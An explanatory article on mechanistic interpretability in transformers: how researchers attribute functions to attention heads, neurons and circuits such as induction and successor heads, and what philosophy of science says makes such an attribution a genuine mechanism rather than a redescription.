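# How functions are assigned to attention heads, neurons and circuits in transformers, and when one counts as a mechanism

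## Attention heads, neurons and circuits, and what it means to give them a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the steps a transformer carries out, by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts text well. Researchers then study the trained network and assign functions to its parts. They say, for example, that one part copies names, that another continues a repeated sequence, or that a group of parts is "the circuit" for comparing two numbers. Such a claim is called a functional attribution, and the parts are called components.

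### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

At every token position, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. They say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix and "writes to" it when it adds its output.

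The vector at any depth is therefore a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the blocks in layers 1 to $L$ have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

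Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives a sum, so the logits also split into separate contributions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each attention head, each MLP block and the starting vector has its own term in the logits. We can therefore ask how much a given head added to the logit of "Paris". The answer can mislead, though, because what a head writes depends on what earlier components wrote. A head whose own term is tiny can still have a large effect on the logits if a later head uses its output.

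### Attention heads

MLP blocks process each position separately. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at some position $j$, which is either the same one or an earlier one. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a "query", and each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a "key". The attention score is the dot product of the two, scaled by the size of the head:

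$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Finally the head adds up the vectors from all the positions in proportion to these weights, after transforming them with two more matrices:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the highest-scoring position can get nearly all the weight. Suppose one of ten positions has a score of 6 and the other nine have a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, the high-scoring position gets a weight of 403/(403 + 9), or about 0.98, and the other nine share the remaining 0.02. The weight also depends on the number of other positions and their scores. The same score of 6 among a thousand positions, with zeros everywhere else, would get a weight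 of only about 0.29. If two of the ten positions scored 6, each would get just under 0.5.

The four matrices act only in pairs, $W_Q$ with $W_K$ and $W_O$ with $W_V$. This observation is central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the field's vocabulary. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify thinking about the two separately with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves all its attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model that has attention but no MLP blocks, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

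The split also explains some odd mistakes. A head might attend from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit might then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the word it attends to, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such "bugs" in the weights of one-layer models.

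A head can give a token a large attention weight and still move little information from it. When no other token matches, some heads put most of their weight on a default token, often the first in the text, and the vector they copy from it is close to zero.

### Neurons, and components with several jobs

The MLP block contains the other kind of component that researchers often label, the neuron. Usage varies: some papers call any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues keep the word for a value that comes straight out of the block's non-linear function, and that is the sense that matters here. Each neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The model takes the dot product of the residual stream with the input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function $g$ (for example, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and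 adds the output weights to the stream, scaled by whatever came out:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\; w^{\text{out}}_u$$

So the input weights act as a pattern detector, and the output weights are what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.

One reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them is that the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour.

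A component can serve several unrelated functions, which makes it polysemantic. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that attention heads are "almost always polysemantic". The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features or functions than it has units by spreading them over shared units. The limited size of the residual stream certainly creates pressure to share. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to it. Still, Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, citing work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own.

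### The model as a graph

Every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so we can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the components, and an edge connects two components wherever the output of one can enter the input of the other. The graph is very dense because whatever a head writes stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

A circuit is a subgraph made up of the components and connections that researchers propose are responsible for a particular behaviour. (In "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word has a narrower meaning, a pair of matrices inside one head.) As Mueller and colleagues remark, the complete graph accounts for everything the model does, but only trivially. A proposed circuit is informative because it leaves out parts of that graph.

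Researchers test whether a component belongs in a circuit in two basic ways. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or an output from another input. In activation patching, they replace the component's output in one run with its output from a run on a different input, and measure how the model's answer changes.

### An induction head, step by step

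The circuit that continues a repeated sequence is probably the best understood in transformers. It needs two attention heads. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in small models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then studied it in larger models.

Suppose the text so far has ten tokens. Token A is at position 3, token B is at position 4, and A appears again at position 10. The model must now predict the eleventh token. B followed A the first time, so B is a reasonable guess.

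1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 4 it attends to position 3 and writes onto B's residual stream a vector that encodes "the token before this one was A". It does the same at every other position, so each token now carries a record of its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* forms its query at position 10 from the token there, which is A. It forms its keys from the records of predecessors. The QK circuit gives a high score where the two match, and that happens at position 4. If the score there is 6 and the other nine are 0, position 4 gets 0.98 of the attention.
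3. The induction head's OV circuit takes the identity of the token at position 4, which is B, and writes a vector at position 10 that raises the logit of B.

The previous-token head is easy to forget because it acts far from the prediction. Without it, the key at position 4 would hold information about B but not A, so the query would have nothing to match. Models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written.

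The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. When A had not appeared earlier, they attended to the first token and did essentially nothing.

In small models, then, researchers can say what each head contributes and how its weights produce that contribution. But people also call a head an "induction head" on much less evidence.

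### What "this head does induction" can mean

Sometimes the phrase means only that the head's attention has a certain pattern on repeated text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard measurement. The researchers feed the model a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they look up how much attention the head pays to the token that came after it in the first copy, and they take the average:

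$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N} A_{N+t-1,\;t}$$

$N$ is 1,000, and $t$ runs from the second position of the first copy to its last. Each term is the attention that position $t$ receives from position $N+t-1$, where the token just before $t$ appears for the second time. A head that always put all its attention on the right token would score 1. But the formula includes only attention weights, so a head could score close to 1 and still write a vector that has no effect on the prediction.

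Olsson and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an induction head must attend in this way and its output must also increase the logit of the token it attends to. This still defines the head by what it does on a test sequence. They chose this definition because analysing the weights directly becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks.

A different claim is that the model *needs* the head in order to continue repeated text. This takes an intervention to establish. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which calls the attention score "observational", adds an ablation measure to it. The test sequence contains three random tokens A B C, then a gap, then A B again, and the measure is how far the logit of C falls when the researchers set the head's output to zero:

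$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{clean}}(C) - \ell_{\text{ablated}}(C)$$

An attention head can show the induction pattern without being needed for the model's behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating the single head with the highest attention score barely affected the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Ablating more than three of the top-scoring heads effectively destroyed that ability. The natural reading is that several heads perform induction and their work overlaps, so the model can do without the top-scoring one.

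A head can also matter for induction without showing the induction attention pattern. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed heads in OLMoE, another open model, during training. One head's score for the induction pattern fell from 156 to 1, so a screen based on attention would have stopped counting it as an induction head. By the end it was attending to earlier copies of the current token, but removing it still lowered the model's performance on induction by 3.1 percentage points. The paper also describes a head that never showed the induction pattern but that induction depends on. This is not too surprising, since the same is true of the previous-token head in the two-layer circuit. Ablating that head stops the model from continuing the sequence by this route, even though the head never attends from the second A to B.

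The strongest claim is that the head's weights perform a specified match-and-copy operation: the QK circuit matches the current token against the records of predecessors, and the OV circuit copies the token at the matching position. Only this claim explains how the model produces the behaviour. A label based on the attention pattern alone, such as "it attends to what came next last time", mostly restates the regularity that needed explaining. An ablation result shows that changing the component changes the behaviour (causal relevance), but not which operation the component contributes (its causal role). Mueller and colleagues make the general point in their survey that finding the influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding.

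In large models, the evidence for a head's function can be much weaker than its label implies. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads that copy literal sequences also complete sequences in which the earlier token is only similar to the current one, as when translating a sentence word by word. They give examples of heads that do this, but say they cannot yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do so in general.

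Even for literal copying, the attention pattern and the ablation result don't determine which operation the head performs, because an induction head can be built in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues note that models whose residual stream contains information about position can use a second algorithm. An earlier head finds the previous A and passes its position along, and a later head then attends one place further on. The later head would show the same attention pattern, and ablating it could do the same damage, but it would use different information. A researcher could test which algorithm the head uses by overwriting the record at position 4 so that it encodes a different predecessor, such as D. The head's attention should move away from position 4 if it matches tokens against records of predecessors, but should stay the same if it works from positions.

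## What makes something a mechanism and not a new description of the behaviour

An account of a system can either redescribe what the system does or describe the mechanism by which it does it. Philosophers of science have worked on this distinction since the 1990s, mostly with biology in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) introduces it with the example of explaining why a powder makes people hallucinate by saying that it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". That answer is true but only renames the capacity that needed explaining. The labels that researchers give to attention heads can likewise either redescribe a head's behaviour or describe the mechanism behind it.

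### Empty and informative labels

The gas law describes how a balloon expands when heated, but it doesn't explain why. The molecular account explains that heating raises the average kinetic energy of the gas molecules, so together they push harder on the walls. Philosophers call this a constitutive explanation because it describes the causal structure inside the thing. An etiological explanation instead cites an earlier cause, such as somebody holding the balloon over a flame, and can be a good explanation without describing the inside. Ablation results are often etiological explanations. "The model got the name wrong because we zeroed this head" explains one failure, but not how the model gets names right.

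The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan call a model of a mechanism purely phenomenal if it describes the inputs, the outputs and whatever modulates them, but leaves out the "relevant internal causal structure". To go beyond this, a model must meet their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Its variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the actual mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Craver and Kaplan claim only that some details are necessary, though critics have often read 3M as demanding every detail.

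The label "name mover head" comes from work on how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". If the label means only "the head that raises the logit of the right name", it identifies which head produces the behaviour but doesn't explain how.

An informative version would specify three steps. At the last position, the head reads a record, left by earlier heads, of which name has already appeared twice. It uses this record to attend to the other name, then writes a vector that raises the logit of whatever name it attends to. A researcher can inspect or overwrite the part of the network that corresponds to each step, and each step has consequences for untested inputs. The head should copy an invented name as readily as "Ann". If we overwrite the record to mark Ann as the repeated name, the head should switch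 to Tom. If three different names appear once each, the record marks none of them, so the head should spread its attention. The empty label makes no prediction in this last case, because there is no right name.

Many accounts fall between a mechanism and a new description of the behaviour. Philosophers call an account with known gaps a mechanism sketch. Filler terms such as "activate" or "inhibitor" often obscure the gaps, as do "boosts", "tracks" and "processes" in interpretability papers. An account can also have no gaps and still be false, in which case it describes only how the system *might* produce the behaviour. For example, either of the two algorithms for induction would continue a repeated sequence, but a given head may use only one of them.

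To get from a possible mechanism to the actual one, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend the strategies of the life sciences: break a capacity into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each to a part of the system (localisation), and then rebuild the system from the account (recomposition). Their main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Chris Olah and colleagues first generated images that strongly excite each neuron, grouped the neurons into families, and followed the connections back to the input. To test the rival hypothesis that the "curve detectors" responded to a handful of particular curved objects, they showed the neurons synthetic curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights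 of a new network by hand, following the account, and found that it responded very similarly to the original on the same images.

Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning that the account would very probably have failed it if it were false. That may be a little generous, since similar responses show only that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, and another algorithm might be enough too. The evidence is stronger because the researchers had also worked out the steps from the trained weights. But the example is unusually favourable because it comes from an early part of a vision model, where the intermediate steps are things people can see.

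### Where a mechanism begins and ends

By the now standard definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose actions and interactions are responsible for it. We therefore have to specify the phenomenon before we can say which parts belong to the mechanism. This principle is known as Glennan's law, after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. It means that a head belongs to a circuit only relative to a particular behaviour on a particular set of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats mechanistic explanation in neural networks as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

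Researchers have some choice in which phenomenon to explain, but the phenomenon has to exist, and they often revise their choice as they work. Someone who sets out to explain how a model copies names might find that the same heads copy every kind of word, and would then do better to explain copying in general.

We also need a rule for which parts belong to a mechanism. Craver proposes mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs if it lies within the system, if some intervention on the part changes the system's behaviour, and if some intervention on the system's behaviour changes what the part does.

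Both directions are needed because either one alone can pick out the wrong component. Suppose an MLP block adds the same large vector to the residual stream on every input. Setting its output to zero would ruin the model's ability to complete names, along with everything else, but the block does the same thing whether or not the model is completing names. An experiment that only removed components and measured the behaviour would wrongly count the block as part of the mechanism. Now suppose a head responds strongly whenever a prompt repeats a name, but no later component uses its output. An experiment that only changed the prompt and measured how components respond would wrongly include that head.

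Craver's proposal requires intervening on the behaviour of the whole, but the theory of causation behind it requires an intervention to change one variable and leave the other free to respond. A whole and its parts don't allow that, because any change to the model's name-completing is already a change to the heads that do it. Critics also found the proposal circular, because "within the system" already assumes a boundary. Craver himself offered it only as a sufficient condition, since some parts that plainly matter fail it. For example, a head whose work other heads duplicate could fail, because removing it alone may change nothing.

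In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied by dropping the idea of causation between a whole and its parts. They treat the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and a component as something that lies causally between the two. The puzzling experiment on "the whole" then changes the input and observes the component, while the other experiment changes the component and observes the output. They can use mutual manipulability to test whether something is a component, and no longer need it to define what a component is.

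In a transformer, activation patching combines these two experiments. Let $h(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$, and let $Y(x, h)$ be the logit of the right answer on prompt $x$ when we set the head's output to $h$. Patching in the head's output from another prompt $x'$ measures

$$\Delta = Y(x, h(x')) - Y(x, h(x))$$

$\Delta$ can differ from zero only if going from $x$ to $x'$ changes the head's output and that change affects the answer. But in such a dense graph, almost every component will have some small $\Delta$. Causal betweenness therefore ranks the components, and the researcher still has to choose a cut-off.

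Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact more strongly within themselves than with what lies outside them. He argued that evolved systems should tend to have this property, using a parable about two watchmakers who keep getting interrupted. One builds watches from stable sub-assemblies and loses only the piece in hand at each interruption. The other builds each watch as a single whole and has to start again. If we divide a nearly decomposable system at the right boundaries, only a few variables pass from one part to the next. If we divide it elsewhere, our boundaries cut across many interactions and our generalisations become clumsy.

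It isn't obvious that trained networks should be like this. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with nothing quite like the watchmaker's interruptions, and the residual stream lets each component read what every earlier one has written. A head does have a clear edge in the architecture, since everything it exchanges with the rest of the model goes through the stream. That doesn't make it a functional part. Four heads that do induction together might be one part, and a head with two unrelated jobs might be two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that mechanisms need not have a single location: localisation is a useful heuristic that scientists sometimes have to abandon. (A related criterion is description length, which favours the boundaries that allow the shortest accurate description of the network.)

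A different requirement, which James Woodward calls modularity, is that we can intervene on one variable without disrupting the functional relationships among the others. This is too easy for a transformer to meet. After we ablate a head, every other component still has the same weights and computes the same function, and only its inputs may differ. So the division into heads and MLP blocks meets this requirement in every transformer, whatever the model has learned.

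### What would count as a head's function

"Function" can mean two different things. On Robert Cummins's account, which Craver adopts, a part's role function is the contribution it makes to some capacity of the larger system that contains it. A kidney has one role in regulating the body's water and another in regulating blood pressure, and an engine's intake valve has a role in producing noise if noise is what we want to explain. We choose the capacity according to our interests, but whether the part plays a role in it is a matter of fact.

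Justin Garson's account is stricter. He counts something as a mechanism for a phenomenon only if it was selected, in some sense, for producing that phenomenon. The natural candidate for an attention head's selected function is whatever effect reduced the loss during training and so led training to give the head its weights.

The two accounts give different answers about the "bugs" in one-layer models, such as the raised probability of "keep … in bay". If we want to explain why the model tends to make that mistake, the head's role is to raise the probability of "bay" after "in". This is not a selected function, because the mistake can only have increased the loss. Training kept the weights because they also make the correct completions more likely.

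A role function can be established from the finished model alone, whereas a selected function also requires showing that the effect reduced the loss during training and that the weights are as they are for that reason. Gradient descent may not even count as selection, since it adjusts a single network and doesn't choose among many. When researchers say, based on ablations, that a head is "for" copying names, they have evidence only of a role function.

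Even role functions are hard to establish by experiment. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, shows this with the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Neuroscientists marked the cells there that were active while mice explored a new place, then reactivated those cells while giving the mice a fear memory somewhere else. When the mice returned to the place they had explored, they froze, although nothing bad had happened to them there. The neuroscientists concluded that the cells store the memory of that place. But Mace counts at least six proposed functions that fit the results, including two that are incompatible with each other, storing a memory and indexing a memory that the cortex stores.

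Mace's preferred remedy is to take a few candidate functions and design an experiment for which they predict different results. One group inhibited the dentate gyrus in mice, either while the mice were learning to fear a place or while they were later recalling that fear. The mice needed the region to learn the fear, but inhibiting it during recall did not stop them from remembering the fear in the place where they had learned it.

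Mace also points out that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they change one part of it. Interpretability researchers can do this exactly and as often as they like. This gives them much better control, but it doesn't narrow down the candidate functions. A head whose removal lowers the logit of "Ann" might copy the name, supply the information another head uses to choose which name to copy, or suppress "Tom" and so shift the balance toward "Ann".

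### From an effect to a role, and from roles to an organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of neuroscience to distinguish several inferences that are easy to confuse.

One step in identifying a mechanism is showing that a network uses the information it represents. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the category of an object a person is looking at can be decoded from broad parts of their visual system, but only some of those representations predict how they categorise it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. To show use, Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing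 the information and checking that later computations change as expected.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add the philosopher Harding's condition that a state represents a property only if it can also *mis*represent it. Copying the state from a prompt that has the property into the model's run on one that lacks it should make the model more likely to treat the second prompt as if it had the property. Only the right content should produce that particular error, so this is a stronger result than a drop in performance after deletion, which almost any damage can cause.

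The next step is to go from showing that a component affects a behaviour to showing what the component does. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. In transformers, ablating a head can instead understate what it does, because later components partly make up for the loss, and by different amounts on different inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to first state the operation they think a component performs, then derive from it where the effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

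Knowing each part's role doesn't show how the roles depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might maintain it redundantly, or each might need the other. Briefly silencing one side disrupted the activity, but it soon recovered. After researchers silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either side can maintain the activity, and each can restore it in the other.

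The induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B seem to do overlapping work. Here too, we can't tell from the ablations whether all the heads work in parallel on every input or some take over only when others fail. To find out, we would have to ablate one head and measure the outputs of the others.

Hu and colleagues draw their cases from other people's experiments, and they give no evidence that claims reached this way hold up better than others. They also warn that all these inferences depend on the measurement. For instance, the result of activation patching can change depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and which metric they use.

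### Two definitions of an induction head

Lawrence Chan's *Behavioral and Mechanistic Definitions (Often Confuse AI Alignment Discussions)* (2023) points out that people use "induction head" in both a behavioural and a mechanistic sense. The behavioural sense covers any head with high scores on repeated random text, while the mechanistic sense requires the head to copy through a specified composition with an earlier head. Chan often met people who confused the two definitions and so believed that researchers understood the inside of large models much better than they did.

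Behavioural definitions are easier to check than mechanistic ones, and they still work when nobody understands the mechanism. People could identify fire correctly for centuries without understanding combustion, while anyone who defined it as the escape of phlogiston had a false definition. But a correct mechanistic definition supports more predictions. If we know how a head copies, we can predict how it will behave on somewhat different text and how various ablations will affect it. Its scores alone don't rule out the possibility that it also uses several other heuristics.

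Alexandre Variengien's *Some Common Confusion About Induction Heads* (2023) describes four heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names that are in the top 10 per cent on both of the scores that define induction heads behaviourally. Two of them serve as name movers in the circuit, acting directly on the output. The other two serve as induction heads whose output reaches the name movers through another set of heads. The behavioural label therefore covers heads with different roles in the same circuit. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when the text is random, because nothing else is useful there.

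There is a good case for keeping the idea of an induction head despite this. A label that describes one function imprecisely is a different problem from a head that has several unrelated functions. If a head that "copies names" turns out to copy any capitalised word, we had its function slightly wrong, but it still has one. Some of the complications with induction heads are like this. For example, they can match two or three earlier tokens instead of one, and Elhage and colleagues had presented the two-head circuit only as the minimal version. Variengien accepts that this circuit seems to be the best short description of what the heads in the small model do, though the heads also use many other paths whose purpose is unclear. Even if a head has a few minor functions, it is still reasonable to name it after its dominant one.

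This defence works best for the small models. If all we know about a head deep inside a large model is its score on random tokens, we don't know how much of what it does is induction.

Behaviour is still a useful source of evidence about mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field has underused it. They recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, where different algorithms can behave differently. The error "keep … in bay", for instance, is a sign of separate QK and OV circuits.

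### One correct decomposition, or several

Williams and colleagues are better known for attacking what they call the "One True Decomposition". They quote a 2025 review of the field's open problems, in which Lee Sharkey and colleagues describe the field's aspiration as "carving neural networks at their joints". The phrase implies that a network has one natural set of parts, whatever we want to explain about it.

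The assumption that a model has one true set of features affects how researchers read their results. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of many "features", few of them active at once. Depending on the experimenter's settings, it finds more and finer features or fewer and coarser ones. If there is one true set, this variation is a defect that better tools should remove. Williams and colleagues think it may not be a defect. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels at the next. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

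Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more realist view. They hold that a network which generalises contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, and that interpretability should recover it. This lets them distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which is the degree to which its intermediate states also match the model's, layer by layer. The second criterion rules out an algorithm that gets the same answers by other means. It has to be paired with a requirement of brevity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi include by asking for explanations that compress, because an exact copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything.

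Yet both sides also agree that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, so they accept several descriptions of the same system. Guaranteeing that a system is safe may take a very precise account, and steering it a much rougher one. The harder case is two incompatible accounts of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, each assigning the work to a different set of heads. A difference in purpose can't explain that conflict. Either the model has two mechanisms, or the standard that both accounts met was too weak. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites several studies in which distinct circuits or combinations of features appear to do the same job, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) calls for reconsidering the role of uniqueness in the field.

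Pluralism, in any case, doesn't protect an empty label. "The head that raises the right name" fails 3M at every grain.

### Tests for a functional claim

These arguments yield seven tests for a claim that a component or circuit is a mechanism. The same claim can pass some tests and fail others.

| Test | What a researcher checks | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction on new inputs | The stated operation predicts what the component does on kinds of prompt that played no part in finding it | Another operation may predict the same thing on those prompts |
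| Causal effect | Changing the component changes the behaviour | Which operation the component contributes |
| Specificity | Removing the circuit harms its own task more than other tasks | How the circuit does the task |
| Uniqueness | A search for other circuits that do equally well finds none | The search may have missed some |
| Interchangeability of internal states | Swapping in a state from another input changes the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts | Whether the algorithm holds beyond the inputs tried |
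| A natural boundary | The parts interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the model | What the parts do |
| Recurrence across training runs | Models trained from different random starting weights develop the same mechanism | Whether the account of it is correct in any one model |

An empty label can pass the tests of causal effect and even specificity, because neither depends on what the label means. It fails the first test because it implies nothing about new inputs. Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefit of a meaningful label with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck the written word "phone" on it, and ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. Once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, they could easily explain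 the mistake and predict it in other cases.

A mechanism that appears in only one training run fails the test of recurrence, but it is still a mechanism of that model. Whether a mechanism recurs also depends on the level at which we describe it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, cites work in which the high-level mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about the algorithm would therefore pass a test of recurrence that a claim about "head 9 in layer 9" would fail.

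## Reading a head's function from its attention patterns and weights

The easiest evidence to gather about a head comes from inspecting it without changing anything. A researcher can look at where the head attends on some text, or multiply its weight matrices together to see which tokens it would promote.

### Labels from attention patterns

Early work mostly looked at attention. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and so can attend both forwards and backwards. For each word, they treated the word a head attended to most as that head's prediction about the sentence's grammar, and compared the predictions with newspaper text annotated by linguists. In one head, the word that direct objects attended to most was their verb 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for the best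 rule that always chose the word a fixed number of places away.

That comparison matters because a simple rule can also score highly. The best head for linking particles to verbs ("up" to "gave") was right 99.1 per cent of the time, but always choosing the previous word was right 91.4 per cent of the time. No single head did well at grammar overall. Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages, and that changing this attention would hardly affect BERT's output. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply.

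In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that we mostly can't explain a model's output by pointing to the words with the most attention. They worked with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3. With the rest of the network fixed, they also often found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

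Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from replaced weights. A network learns the parts that compute its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights on one input doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. They therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention could not differ as much as when weights were replaced on single inputs, and it was less useful. A simple classifier that weighted the words of film reviews by the original attention scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy. With the alternative attention it scored 0.700, below the 0.863 it got by weighting all words equally. They also pointed out that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

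I think both sides were partly right, because attention weights aren't arbitrary but are a poor guide to which inputs matter. The same problem appears in transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a model whose inputs are numbered coefficients from number theory. Coefficients 11 and 13 got the most attention, but 11 wasn't among the ten with the largest effects in activation patching. Coefficient 31 had the largest effect, yet it got almost no attention in the head that the paper compares.

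### What a head writes

An attention pattern leaves out what the head does with the token it attends to. For that we need the OV circuit, and we can read it without running the model:

1. Take the starting vector of a token, such as "Monday". The columns of the embedding matrix $W_E$ hold these vectors.
2. Multiply it by $W_O W_V$. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that vector.
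3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns residual-stream vectors into logits. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the largest numbers belong to the tokens that the head promotes.

Doing this for every token at once gives a table:

$$T = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

Each column of the table is a token the head might attend to, and each row is a token it might promote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look at selected parts. For a head that copies tokens, for instance, the diagonal entries are large. The table leaves out layer normalisation and whatever earlier layers have added to each token's starting vector before the head reads it.

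Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, partly corrected for this by passing the starting vector through the model's first MLP block before applying the head. They used the corrected table to look for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". They tested numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days and months, and letters. A head passes on "Monday" if the "Monday" column has a larger entry for "Tuesday" than for any other day, even if some unrelated word has a larger entry still. It counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of all the tokens tested. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

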